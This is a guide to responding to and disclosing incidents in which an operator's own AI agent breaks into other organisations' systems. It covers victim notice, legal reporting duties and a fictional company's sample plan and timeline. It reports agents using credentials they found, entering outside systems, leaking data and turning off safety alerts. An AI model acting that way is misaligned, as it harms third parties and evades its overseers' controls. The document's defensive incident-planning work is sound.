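In conventional cases, responders sometimes delay a notice to avoid alerting the intruder. That reason mostly no longer applies when the intruder is the operator's own agent and the operator has already stopped it.

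Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform even with partial information". KBC reports that OpenAI's new rule is to notify the affected organisation first and then work through the facts with it. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company would notify the Australian authorities within days, or sooner. Waiting days is too long if a working password is on a public website. For incidents at levels 3 and 4, the operator should aim to telephone the victim within 24 hours of having good evidence of whom the agent affected, unless the law sets a shorter deadline.

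Early notice works only if the operator separates what it found in its logs from what it suspects. For example, the first message should include the fact that the agent read 46 bookings, but a theory that the agent thought it was helping a customer can wait until somebody has tested it.

### Updates and repairs

Later notices should begin by correcting any errors in the first one. They should also explain where the copied data went. OpenAI's agents had put some of Hugging Face's private data in public datasets, so deleting OpenAI's own copy would not have removed it from them. In September, Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask which credentials and data the company had kept and where the rest had gone. He put similar pressure on Anthropic (Casar, 2026).

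The operator can help with the repair by supplying log extracts, answering questions and asking platforms to remove files. Anthropic gave the Python package registry technical details for recognising the harmful package and related activity. But the operator shouldn't go back into the victim's system to clean up, because it has no more permission to enter than its agent had and could destroy evidence.

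If an evaluation partner ran the test, the contract should specify which company notifies the victim. Otherwise, each company could assume that the other had done it. OpenAI has disclosed a case much like one of Anthropic's. During a test run by Irregular, OpenAI's model attacked a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular paused the evaluations and began an audit, and OpenAI reports that the affected third parties have received notice.

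### Reporting flaws to software vendors

A software vendor needs to know which version has the flaw and how to reproduce it but, unlike a victim, usually doesn't need to know whose data the agent read. The operator should report the flaw privately, because the vendor's other customers remain exposed until there is a patch.

On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of its package service. The next day it told JFrog, which makes the service's software, about the flaw the agents had used. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reported further flaws, helped JFrog reproduce them and tested the patches. By then it had had a written procedure for such reports for almost a year. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other people's software, including software it uses itself.

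The Medicare email seems to have come from the same kind of procedure. It reported a vulnerability, offered supporting evidence and went to an inbox for such reports. That would have suited a vendor with a flaw in its product, but Services Australia was also the victim of a break-in. An operator should report the flaw and the break-in in separate messages, even if both go to the same organisation, and mark the one about the break-in as urgent.

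### What to publish, and when

Operators should tell victims about an incident before they tell the public. On 18 September, staff in the Australian minister's office read about OpenAI's new timetable for publishing incidents and worried that the Medicare case might be published next. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A short delay for repairs is reasonable, but an operator shouldn't let one victim block publication indefinitely, because other organisations may need the information and the operator can usually publish it without naming the victim. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI generally withholds organisations' names when necessary to protect them, and that the organisations can still disclose the incidents themselves.

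Publishing an incident can also uncover others. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Casar points out that nothing in Anthropic's answer to Congress suggests its own systems would otherwise have caught the incidents.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's publication framework lets the company issue an initial notice before an investigation ends. Any employee can flag a case for review, and can take it to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. But the framework is voluntary, and complex cases involving third parties generally go on the slowest track. The operator should therefore notify victims on a separate timetable.

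Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, has counted 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Public reports fully explained the root cause of only 24 per cent of the incidents and gave the exact model and version for 12 per cent.

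Manifold's 70-day figure combines slow detection with slow disclosure, so it doesn't measure how long victims waited for a private notice. Anthropic published about three months after the earliest of its first three incidents, but told the victims three days after identifying them. The Medicare case took 97 days to become public, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 43 of them. The figure also leaves out incidents that nobody has published. Still, it suggests that an organisation relying on the news to learn of its own breach could wait a long time.

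Rep. Greg Casar and Anthropic disagreed about what the company should disclose after the first announcement. On 10 August, Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient, saying that Anthropic had released no logs and had left most of the questions at least partly unanswered. He wanted to know whether the three incidents were the only ones, how often Anthropic's internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, and whom the company had told.

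Casar quotes Anthropic as replying that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". He objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. He had a point, since Anthropic's later tests showed that one of its two production safeguards would have blocked only two of the three incidents.

The later assessment answered several of his questions. It disclosed the fourth incident, described the experiments and released the transcript of the harmful package, which Anthropic had promised in July to publish within a week. Anthropic also gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. METR's review should be a better check on Anthropic's account than another letter from the company.

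Casar also asked for Anthropic's internal rules on when it tells affected parties and the government. A smaller operator could answer such a request with its incident plan and a one-page record of each notice, showing when it identified the recipient, when it sent the message and when a person replied.

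## What the law requires to be reported, by whom and by when

When an agent breaks into somebody else's system, most reporting laws require the organisation that held the data to report it. The operator that ran the agent must report a breach of data it was already responsible for, such as its own customers' records, but none of the laws below clearly requires it to tell outsiders that its agent has been in their systems. Developers of the model have their own duties under newer AI laws, though some of those laws apply only if somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous.

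None of this is legal advice. The rules differ between countries and several are about to change, so an operator should ask a lawyer which ones apply before launching an agent.

### Controllers and processors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has a very similar version. Under both, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. For example, the insurer is the controller of its customers' claims, and a company that stores the claims for it is a processor.

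A personal data breach is a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this definition includes accidents and has never required a human attacker, so a break-in by an agent counts.

Once a controller knows about a breach, it must tell the data protection authority promptly, and within 72 hours if it can, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must tell them too. A processor must tell its controller without undue delay, but doesn't have to notify the authority.

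In the earlier example, the insurer's claims agent entered a garage's booking system and posted 12 bookings on a file-sharing site, along with one of the insurer's own claims. The GDPR would divide the reporting like this:

- The insurer is the controller of the claim. It notifies the authority and, if the claim contains medical details, probably the customer as well.
- The garage is the controller of the bookings. Its 72 hours start when it learns of the break-in, most likely from the insurer's phone call.
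- The company that hosts the booking system is the garage's processor. If it notices the break-in first, it has to tell the garage.
- The model's developer may be the insurer's processor, if it handles claims on the insurer's behalf. It would then have to tell the insurer about the leaked claim, but it owes the garage nothing under these rules.

Mondaq notes that the victim remains the regulated party and will face the usual scrutiny of its security, whoever or whatever attacked it. The garage therefore has to report a break-in that the insurer's agent carried out, and may have to explain why one stolen password was enough to get in.

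The garage might not have to report anything in the United States. US breach laws generally apply when someone without authorisation acquires certain kinds of personal information, such as Social Security numbers, financial credentials or health information, according to Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026). Names, phone numbers and number plates wouldn't qualify in many states.

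### When the agent brings back a stranger's data

The insurer may now have copies of the garage's bookings in its logs, which might make it a controller of personal data it never meant to collect. No court appears to have decided this question in a case involving an AI agent.

The argument against treating the insurer as the controller is that nobody there decided to read the bookings. A controller decides the purpose of using the data, and the insurer's purpose was to handle claims. When an employee looks up a neighbour's records out of curiosity, European regulators may treat the employee as the controller of that use, because the employee chose its purpose.

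That comparison doesn't help the insurer much, because an agent isn't a legal person and can't be a controller. The insurer also chose the task, the tools and the access, and the agent read the bookings while doing the insurer's work. If the insurer isn't the controller of the copies, nobody is, and a regulator is unlikely to accept that.

The insurer's status is clearer once it finds the copies, because it then has to decide whether to keep them as evidence, who may see them and when to delete them. Those are decisions about why and how to use personal data, so from then on the insurer is very probably a controller. It needs a legal basis for keeping the copies and has to store them securely. It may also have to inform the people in the bookings, usually within a month, with exceptions where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the copies later leak from the insurer's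 evidence store, that is the insurer's own breach, and a new 72-hour reporting period starts.

It is less clear whether the insurer must report the 12 bookings on the file-sharing site, because the agent posted them before anybody at the insurer knew it had them. The insurer could argue that it wasn't yet a controller and that only the garage has a breach to report, but a regulator that disagreed could fine it for failing to notify. It would be safer for the insurer to add a paragraph about the bookings to the notification it already has to make about the claim, explaining that the garage is reporting them too.

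However, the GDPR does not generally require organisations to report their own violations. Collecting the bookings was probably unlawful, but the insurer has to notify the authority only if a security breach also affected data for which it was the controller. An operator whose agent reads a stranger's records without copying anything may therefore not have to report the incident.

### The main reporting duties

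The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours from awareness for the authority; without undue delay for the people | Yes |
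| GDPR and UK GDPR | Personal data breach | Processor | Its controller | Without undue delay | Yes |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Incident with a significant impact on the organisation's services | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours from awareness for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, and a month after that for a final report | Yes, through national laws |
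| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Deployer | The provider first, then the authorities and any importer or distributor | Immediately | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Provider | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No practical effect until the same dates |
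| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most advanced general-purpose models | Model provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Developers that have signed | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, but voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer of a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Yes |
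| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Developer of a frontier model | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| US securities rule on cyber incidents | Material cybersecurity incident | Listed company | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 4 business days after finding it material | Yes |
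| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident | Covered organisations in 16 sectors | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | No |
| Australia's data breach scheme | Breach likely to cause somebody serious harm | The organisation that holds the information | Information Commissioner and the people affected | As soon as practicable; up to 30 days to assess a suspicion | Yes |

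The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus that delayed the AI Act's human oversight duties, postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and contain most of the rules for them. It did not change the text of Article 73, which had an original start date of 2 August 2026, but a provider can't have a high-risk system to report on until the definition applies. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, therefore gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the reporting duty. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these fixed dates replaced a proposal to tie the delay to the readiness of standards.

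The Omnibus also changed who receives some of these reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will generally report to the AI Office, which will pass the information to the national authority. If the insurer buys a high-risk agent from a software company that uses another developer's model, the software company will normally report to the national authority.

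A separate EU proposal would give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach and raise the threshold for reporting. It was still a proposal in August, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The same package would create a single entry point for reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and the rules for financial firms, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Operators should plan for the 72-hour deadline and separate reports until the law changes.

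The American rule, which CISA proposed in 2024, is closer to taking effect. CISA estimates that it would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*). The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA; others may do so voluntarily. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*).

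Financial firms in the EU, including most insurers, must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It requires a first notification within 4 hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Some firms have until noon on the next working day if the deadline falls on a weekend.

### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose the agent accessed only the garage's bookings. It read some names and phone numbers, and nobody was hurt. This is much like the 2026 incidents, in which agents entered other organisations' systems and caused no known injuries. Most laws written specifically for AI wouldn't require a report.

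California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
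- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

The garage break-in fits none of these. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if they could cause harm on that scale. The last kind of incident requires no injury, so it could cover some of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's agents that turned off safety alerts fit it better than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have to report the safety-alert case only if it involved deception and showed an increased catastrophic risk.

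New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, closely follows California's definitions, so it probably won't cover the garage either. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
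- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only the third could apply to the garage. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, which the GDPR exists partly to protect, so the definition, read literally, would cover an agent that unlawfully read one stranger's phone number. But it would be odd to call that "serious", and Legal 500 describes the Act's incident rules as aimed at safety harms rather than the confidentiality and integrity of data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system for regulators as one purpose of reporting, which is a reason to interpret the definition more broadly.

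Even on a broad reading, Articles 26 and 73 of the EU AI Act wouldn't apply today. A claims agent that only drafts letters probably won't count as high-risk in 2027 either. Article 55 applies now, but only to the model's developer. According to Mondaq, whether an incident is serious depends on its consequences, and the Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. The Act's exclusion for testing before release might not have covered all of the Hugging Face intrusion, because one of the two models involved was already on sale.

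The voluntary code is more likely to cover a break-in. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with Article 55. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a 5-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must then send updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). One stolen password at a garage may not be serious enough to report, but a developer whose agents had taken production credentials from another company would struggle to argue that the breach wasn't serious. The developer would still report to the AI Office rather than to the victim.

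General cybersecurity laws don't help the garage much either. NIS2 requires organisations to report incidents that significantly affect their own services. If a hospital's agent breaks into a supplier's database while the hospital keeps running normally, the hospital probably has nothing to report. The US securities rule covers incidents that endanger the listed company's own systems or the information in them. The proposed CIRCIA rule applies to an organisation that "experiences" an incident, which most naturally means the victim. Australia's scheme applies to the organisation that holds the information, and only if serious harm is likely. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records in the Medicare portal, so the scheme probably didn't require anyone to give notice.

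The law has a gap when an operator's agent harms others. If an insurer's agent breaks into a garage's system, the garage must report the break-in once it knows about it, but the insurer, which knows first, has no clear statutory duty to tell the garage. Reporting therefore depends on the victim noticing, and in 2026 several victims hadn't. A simple fix would be to require operators to notify an affected third party within a fixed time of having good evidence that their agent entered its system, whether or not personal data was involved. Until a law requires this, operators have to include the rule in their own plans.

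### Deadlines from a Friday evening

European regulators generally treat a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been affected. If an alert arrived at 16:30 on Friday 4 December 2026, and a responder confirmed at 18:00 that an agent had posted customers' medical details on a public website, the reporting period would start at 18:00. Leaving the alert unread until Monday wouldn't delay the start, because regulators expect operators to investigate promptly.

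Few operators are subject to all these laws. The table shows when each deadline would fall for an operator that is, assuming the incident met each law's definition.

| Duty | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 warning | Awareness, Friday 18:00 | Saturday 5 December, 18:00 |
| GDPR and UK GDPR notification | Awareness, Friday 18:00 | Monday 7 December, 18:00 |
| NIS2 notification | Awareness, Friday 18:00 | Monday 7 December, 18:00 |
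| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach (developers only) | Awareness of the model's involvement, here also Friday 18:00 | Wednesday 9 December |
| SEC filing | A finding that the incident is material, here on Wednesday 9 December | Tuesday 15 December |
| SB 53 (developers only) | Discovery, Friday | Saturday 19 December |
| Australian assessment, if the operator only suspects a breach | Suspicion, Friday | Sunday 3 January |
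| NIS2 final report | Sending the notification, here on Monday 7 December | Thursday 7 January |

The deadlines set in hours run through the weekend. If the insurer's office is open from 09:00 to 18:00, only 9 of the 72 hours fall within office hours, compared with 27 if the responder had confirmed the breach at 09:00 on a Monday. EU rules on counting time may slightly extend the actual deadline, which falls on a Monday, but a plan shouldn't rely on this. The general counsel, who decides on the insurer's notices, therefore needs a weekend deputy, as the agent's owner does.

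A GDPR notification should describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the measures taken, and give a contact for questions. If the insurer doesn't have all these details by Monday, it can supply the rest later, as long as it does so without further undue delay. On Monday it might write that the agent posted three customers' claims, that the website has removed them and that the insurer doesn't yet know whether anyone downloaded them.

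Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the SEC's filing deadline runs from the date the company determines that an incident is material, rather than from the incident itself. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In the table, the company decides this on Wednesday 9 December and has until Tuesday 15 December to file. If it had decided on the evening of Friday 4 December, it would have had to file by Thursday 10 December.

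The rule requires a company to decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it. The plan could require a materiality meeting within 48 hours of any level 4 alert and a record of what the company knew and why it decided as it did. A leak of three claims would rarely be material to a large insurer, but it could be if the insurer had to switch off every agent for a month as a result.

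A victim's deadlines depend on when it learns of the break-in. If the insurer phones the garage at 20:00 on Friday, the garage has until 20:00 on Monday to notify the authority, for which it will need the list of bookings. If the insurer emails an inbox that nobody checks over the weekend, a regulator might have to decide whether the garage became aware on Friday or on Monday. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's message, nearly half of the 72 hours the GDPR would allow.

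### What a contract can add

The insurer may depend on other companies for the facts it has to report, especially if the agent runs on their systems. Legal 500 warns that AI vendors' contracts may not cover cooperation with a forensic investigation. Under the GDPR, a controller's contract with a processor must require the processor to help with breach notifications, but this doesn't apply if the agent exposed no personal data or if the developer isn't a processor.

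According to the Future of Life Institute, developers commit under the EU's code to letting downstream companies, users and others report incidents to them. The insurer also needs reports in the other direction, from the developer. If the developer's monitoring detects the claims agent testing a boundary, or the same model has misbehaved for another customer, the insurer may want to stop its agents that day.

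A supply contract could include these terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| The insurer's own agents | The developer tells the insurer within 24 hours of having good evidence that one of them acted outside its scope, even if some facts are missing |
| Other customers' agents | The developer warns the insurer within 5 days if the same model has got past a similar limit elsewhere. It needn't name the customer |
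| Notice to the developer | The insurer tells the developer within 24 hours about any level 3 or 4 incident |
| Logs | The developer keeps the prompts, tool calls, results and model version for 12 months, and supplies them within 24 hours of a request |
| Cooperation | The developer provides a contact who can answer at any hour, and helps with regulators' questions |
| Confidentiality | Neither company's confidentiality terms prevent a notice to an affected third party or an authority |

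Logs should be kept long enough to cover incidents that are discovered late. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that, before signing a contract, operators pick one important agent workflow and check whether the records alone show what instructions the agent had, which credentials it used and whom it contacted. They also check which of those records an agent could edit and which would still exist 90 days later. If the answers depend on logs that only the developer has, the contract should cover those logs.

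Notice periods add up when notice has to pass through several companies. Suppose the insurer bought its agent from a software company, which uses another developer's model. If each contract allows 72 hours to give notice, the insurer might not hear about a leak until six days after the developer discovered it. European regulators generally count the insurer's own 72 hours from when its processor, the software company, tells it about the leak, so the insurer may not have missed a deadline even though the claims could have been public for all six days.

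According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the 15 days will run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the insurer used a high-risk agent and took 10 days to tell its provider about an incident, the provider could have only 5 days left to report it. Article 25 will also require companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider what information, access and help they will give. The Omnibus makes violations of that requirement punishable by fines.

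A small operator probably can't get a large developer to agree to all these terms. It can ask for the 24-hour notice first, since it can't get that information any other way. It can replace some of the missing log access by routing the agent's requests through its own gateway and keeping a copy of them. A software company that resells the model may be more willing to accept these terms than the developer.

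The contracts between the insurer and its suppliers give the garage no right to a notice unless the companies write one in. Lowenstein Sandler makes a similar point about the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked, which were outside the contractual chain. Platforms are sometimes an exception, because the operator or its agent may have accepted their terms. GitHub confirmed that the agent's activity in the AISI incident violated its terms. Lowenstein Sandler thinks a contract claim may be the most immediate legal consequence in such cases.

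### Liability and what to write in a report

It is unclear whether anyone commits an offence when an agent breaks into a system without being told to. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised. How this applies to an operator that neither planned the intrusion nor knew about it is untested, according to Mondaq. Lowenstein Sandler thinks American laws against unauthorised access may be relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Such cases could take years to settle, but the GDPR's 72-hour notification deadline doesn't depend on their outcome.

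According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident under the Act isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That position doesn't give the operator immunity, and it doesn't cover a voluntary letter to a garage. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that an AI-driven incident may create liability for the organisation that developed or deployed the agent as well as for the victim. A lawyer should therefore read the notice before it goes out, within a time limit set in the plan, such as two hours for a level 4 incident.

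The uncertainty should affect the report's wording more than its timing. The insurer can report which account the agent used, when it logged in and what it copied without saying whether it thinks this was a crime. It should also leave out theories about what the agent believed, because investigators could use them to judge whether the insurer should have foreseen the break-in.

The insurer should be especially careful to report accurately when its own staff found out. If a responder learned at 18:00 that the agent was inside the garage's system and let it continue until 20:00, the insurer can hardly claim that nobody knew about the access during those last two hours. A report that gives only the time the run ended would look misleading once the logs came out.

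## A complete plan and a rehearsal of it

Larkfield is a fictional company of 30 people that maintains software for 40 customers. Its coding agent fixes faults in the customers' repositories every night from 22:00 to 06:00, with a separate run for each customer. Larkfield grades incidents on the four-level scale described earlier, and the rest of its plan fits on about three pages.

### The sample plan

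Every prompt includes the scope:

- Targets: You should work only in the repository named in this task.
- Actions: You may read code, edit a separate copy of it and run tests. You should not change the live version, publish software or delete anything outside your copy.
- Network: You should connect only to this repository and to Larkfield's package store.
- Data: You should not copy anyone's personal data into code, tests or messages.
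- Credentials: You should use only the credentials issued for this run. If you find another one, don't use or copy it. Note which file it is in and carry on.
- Spending and people: You should not buy anything, open an account or contact anyone.
- Anything else: If this list doesn't allow it, you should not do it. If you get stuck, stop and report why.

There are three stop conditions.

| Part | Block | Automatic termination | Pause |
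|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent tries to change a live version | The agent uses a credential that Larkfield didn't issue for the run | The agent requests addresses outside its scope |
| Detector | The hosting platform's permissions | The gateway, which compares its log with the run's credential list every two minutes | The gateway |
| Threshold | One attempt | One use | Three requests in an hour |
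| Action | Refuse, and record it | End all 40 runs, close the network, page the responder, owner and incident lead | Pause all 40 runs and page the responder |
| Time limit | Next working day | 15 minutes for a person to take charge | 30 minutes to show that the activity is in scope |
| Default | The live version stays as it was | The runs stay ended | The paused runs end |

Five people have named roles.

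| Role | Person | Hours and powers |
|---|---|---|
| On-call responder | Callum Reid this week, from a rota of four | 22:00 to 06:00. Ends any run and revokes the agent's credentials |
| Accountable owner | Helen Stroud, head of maintenance | Sunday to Thursday nights. Has the responder's powers, can suspend the service and can spend $10,000 on outside help |
| Deputy | Marek Dudek, senior engineer | Friday and Saturday nights, or after 5 minutes without an answer from Stroud. Has the same powers |
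| Incident lead | Anita Rao, head of IT; Dudek if she doesn't answer within 5 minutes | Any hour. Directs the response and telephones outsiders without further approval |
| Restart approver | Jon Beck, finance director | Office hours. His pay doesn't depend on the agent |

The credential list includes the key that makes the others.

| Credential | What it opens | Lifetime | Who revokes it | Time in the last test |
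|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token, one per run | One customer's repository | 1 hour, renewed during the run | On-call responder | 2 minutes |
| Package store token, one per run | Downloads only | 1 hour, renewed during the run | On-call responder | 2 minutes |
| Model key, held at the gateway | Model output for every run | 90 days | On-call responder | 1 minute |
| Token-issuing key, which agents never see | All 40 repositories | 1 year | Head of IT | 20 minutes |

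The contact list has a row for each of the 40 customers and for several other organisations. These are five of the rows.

| Organisation | First contact | Second contact | Last test call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | Duty engineer, 020 7946 0112 | Technical director, 020 7946 0118 | 3 November |
| Customer B | Security manager, 020 7946 0143 | Duty engineer, 020 7946 0147 | 11 August |
| Hosting platform | Security reporting form | Account manager's mobile | 3 November |
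| Model developer | Incident line, any hour | Security address | 3 November |
| Outside lawyer, who handles notices to authorities | Partner's mobile | Firm's night line | 3 November |

After a level 3 or 4 incident, Beck approves a restart only when he has evidence that Larkfield has met the six restart conditions described earlier. The plan fills in the details:

- The supervised agent that looks for another way out has to fail for eight hours, the length of a normal night.
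- The replay of the incident's records has to raise a level 4 alert at the gateway.
- The test alert has to end all 40 runs within three minutes.
- Staff have to search 90 days of gateway logs and tell every affected customer.
- Stroud records the decision about the model.

For the first two nights after a restart, the agent works for five customers who have agreed to it.

### The incident at 02:10

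Customer A builds part of customer B's ordering system. Two years ago, one of A's developers left a key to that system in a test file. On a Tuesday night, the agent is trying to repair a failing test in A's repository and needs some sample orders. It finds the key and uses it.

| Time | What Larkfield knows | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Nothing | The agent enters B's ordering system |
| 02:12 | A's run used a key ending "x9" that Larkfield never issued | The gateway raises a level 4 alert and starts ending every run |
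| 02:13 | All 40 runs have ended and the network is closed | The software keeps the machines so that staff can copy them |
| 02:17 | The key and the address it went to, but not whether it worked | Reid takes charge. He decides to leave everything stopped and not to test the key |
| 02:21 | The run's own tokens no longer work | Reid has revoked them and checked that they fail |
| 02:24 | The address belongs to B, and the agent opened 60 orders | Rao, who has joined as incident lead, decides to phone B before looking for other victims |
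| 02:29 | B's security manager isn't answering | Rao tries the second number |
| 02:35 | B's duty engineer is on the line | Rao gives him the time, the address and the key's last characters |
| 02:41 | B has disabled the key | Stroud phones A, which has to remove the key and find out who else could read it |
| 02:55 | The orders contain names and home addresses | Rao emails B a written notice and calls the lawyer |
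| 03:20 | No other run in 90 days used an unlisted credential | Reid starts looking for the reason the gateway let the connection through |

Larkfield detected the incident in 2 minutes, stopped the runs in 3, revoked its own tokens in 11 and reached a person at B in 25. The most important key kept working for 31 minutes because only B could disable it.

Reid finds that the gateway had one list of permitted addresses for all 40 runs. Each run could therefore reach every customer's systems, regardless of its written scope, and the pause condition never applied. The two-minute check was also too slow to stop the agent from reading 60 orders. Larkfield will give each run its own list and have the gateway refuse unlisted credentials before they leave the network.

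These times depend on people answering their pages. If Reid, Stroud and Rao had all slept through theirs, the runs would still have ended at 02:13, but B wouldn't have heard until Dudek answered.

### The same night with a conventional plan

Suppose instead that Larkfield has an ordinary security plan. It treats a login with a valid credential as legitimate, and the only address it lists for B is the one that receives invoices.

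| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:10 | The agent enters B's system. The log records a successful login, and nobody gets an alert |
| 05:40 | The agent finishes its task and the run ends. By now it has opened 4,100 orders and copied 300 into a test file |
| 09:20 | An engineer checking the night's work sees realistic names in the file and asks A whether they are invented |
| 11:05 | A replies that the orders are real and belong to B |
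| 11:10 | Larkfield declares an incident and cancels the next night's runs |
| 11:30 | Staff email B's invoice address |
| Wednesday 10:15 | B's security manager finally sees the message and phones |
| 10:25 | B disables the key |

| Measured from 02:10 | Plan for agents | Conventional plan |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 minutes | 9 hours |
| Stop | 3 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes, when the run finished by itself |
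| Notify B | 25 minutes | 32 hours 5 minutes |
| Disable B's key | 31 minutes | 32 hours 15 minutes |

The missing contact caused a longer delay than the rule about credentials. Larkfield took 9 hours to recognise the incident and 20 minutes to write the email, then waited 22 hours 45 minutes for the right person to read it. But the credential rule caused more damage, because it let the agent read another 4,040 orders.

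Many conventional plans would do better than this one. For example, B's own monitoring might have noticed a login from an unfamiliar address, but Larkfield can't count on that.

METR, one of the reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion, has had a similar problem with a human intruder. In March 2026, somebody stole a key from a dashboard that one of its researchers had built for running agents. According to METR (2026), the thief used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 worth of credits. METR often runs very large tests, so heavy use looked normal. The credits were free, so METR received no bill, and nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key. Once staff realised that no evaluation explained the usage, they revoked the researcher's access, stopped and copied the server, replaced every credential on it and told the AI company concerned.

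### Rehearsing the plan

Larkfield can turn the first timeline into a discussion exercise. A facilitator reads out one row at a time and asks each person what they would do and who gave them the authority. The facilitator should hold back anything staff wouldn't yet know, so at 02:17 nobody should learn that the key worked until somebody asks for the log. The facilitator can make the exercise harder by announcing that Stroud is on a plane, or that a customer needs its repair by morning. The exercise takes about an hour and is good for finding missing names, but it can't show whether the software works.

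In a live shutdown test, a script presents a decoy credential to the gateway while all 40 runs are active, and the gateway should respond as it would to an agent. Testing with only one run might miss a fault that appears only when the software has to end 40 at once. Staff should then repeat the test with the automatic stop switched off, because on 20 September OpenAI's automatic mechanism failed and a person had to end the run by hand.

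For the revocation test, staff pick a random credential from the list. A script uses it every ten seconds while the responder revokes it, and the service's log shows when it last worked. Staff should also replace the token-issuing key once a year, since that is the credential they will be most reluctant to replace in a real incident.

The rehearsal should include an out-of-hours page on an unannounced night. The responder has to log in and end a test run, because tapping "acknowledge" shows only that they received the page.

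| Rehearsal | How often | Pass | Evidence for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
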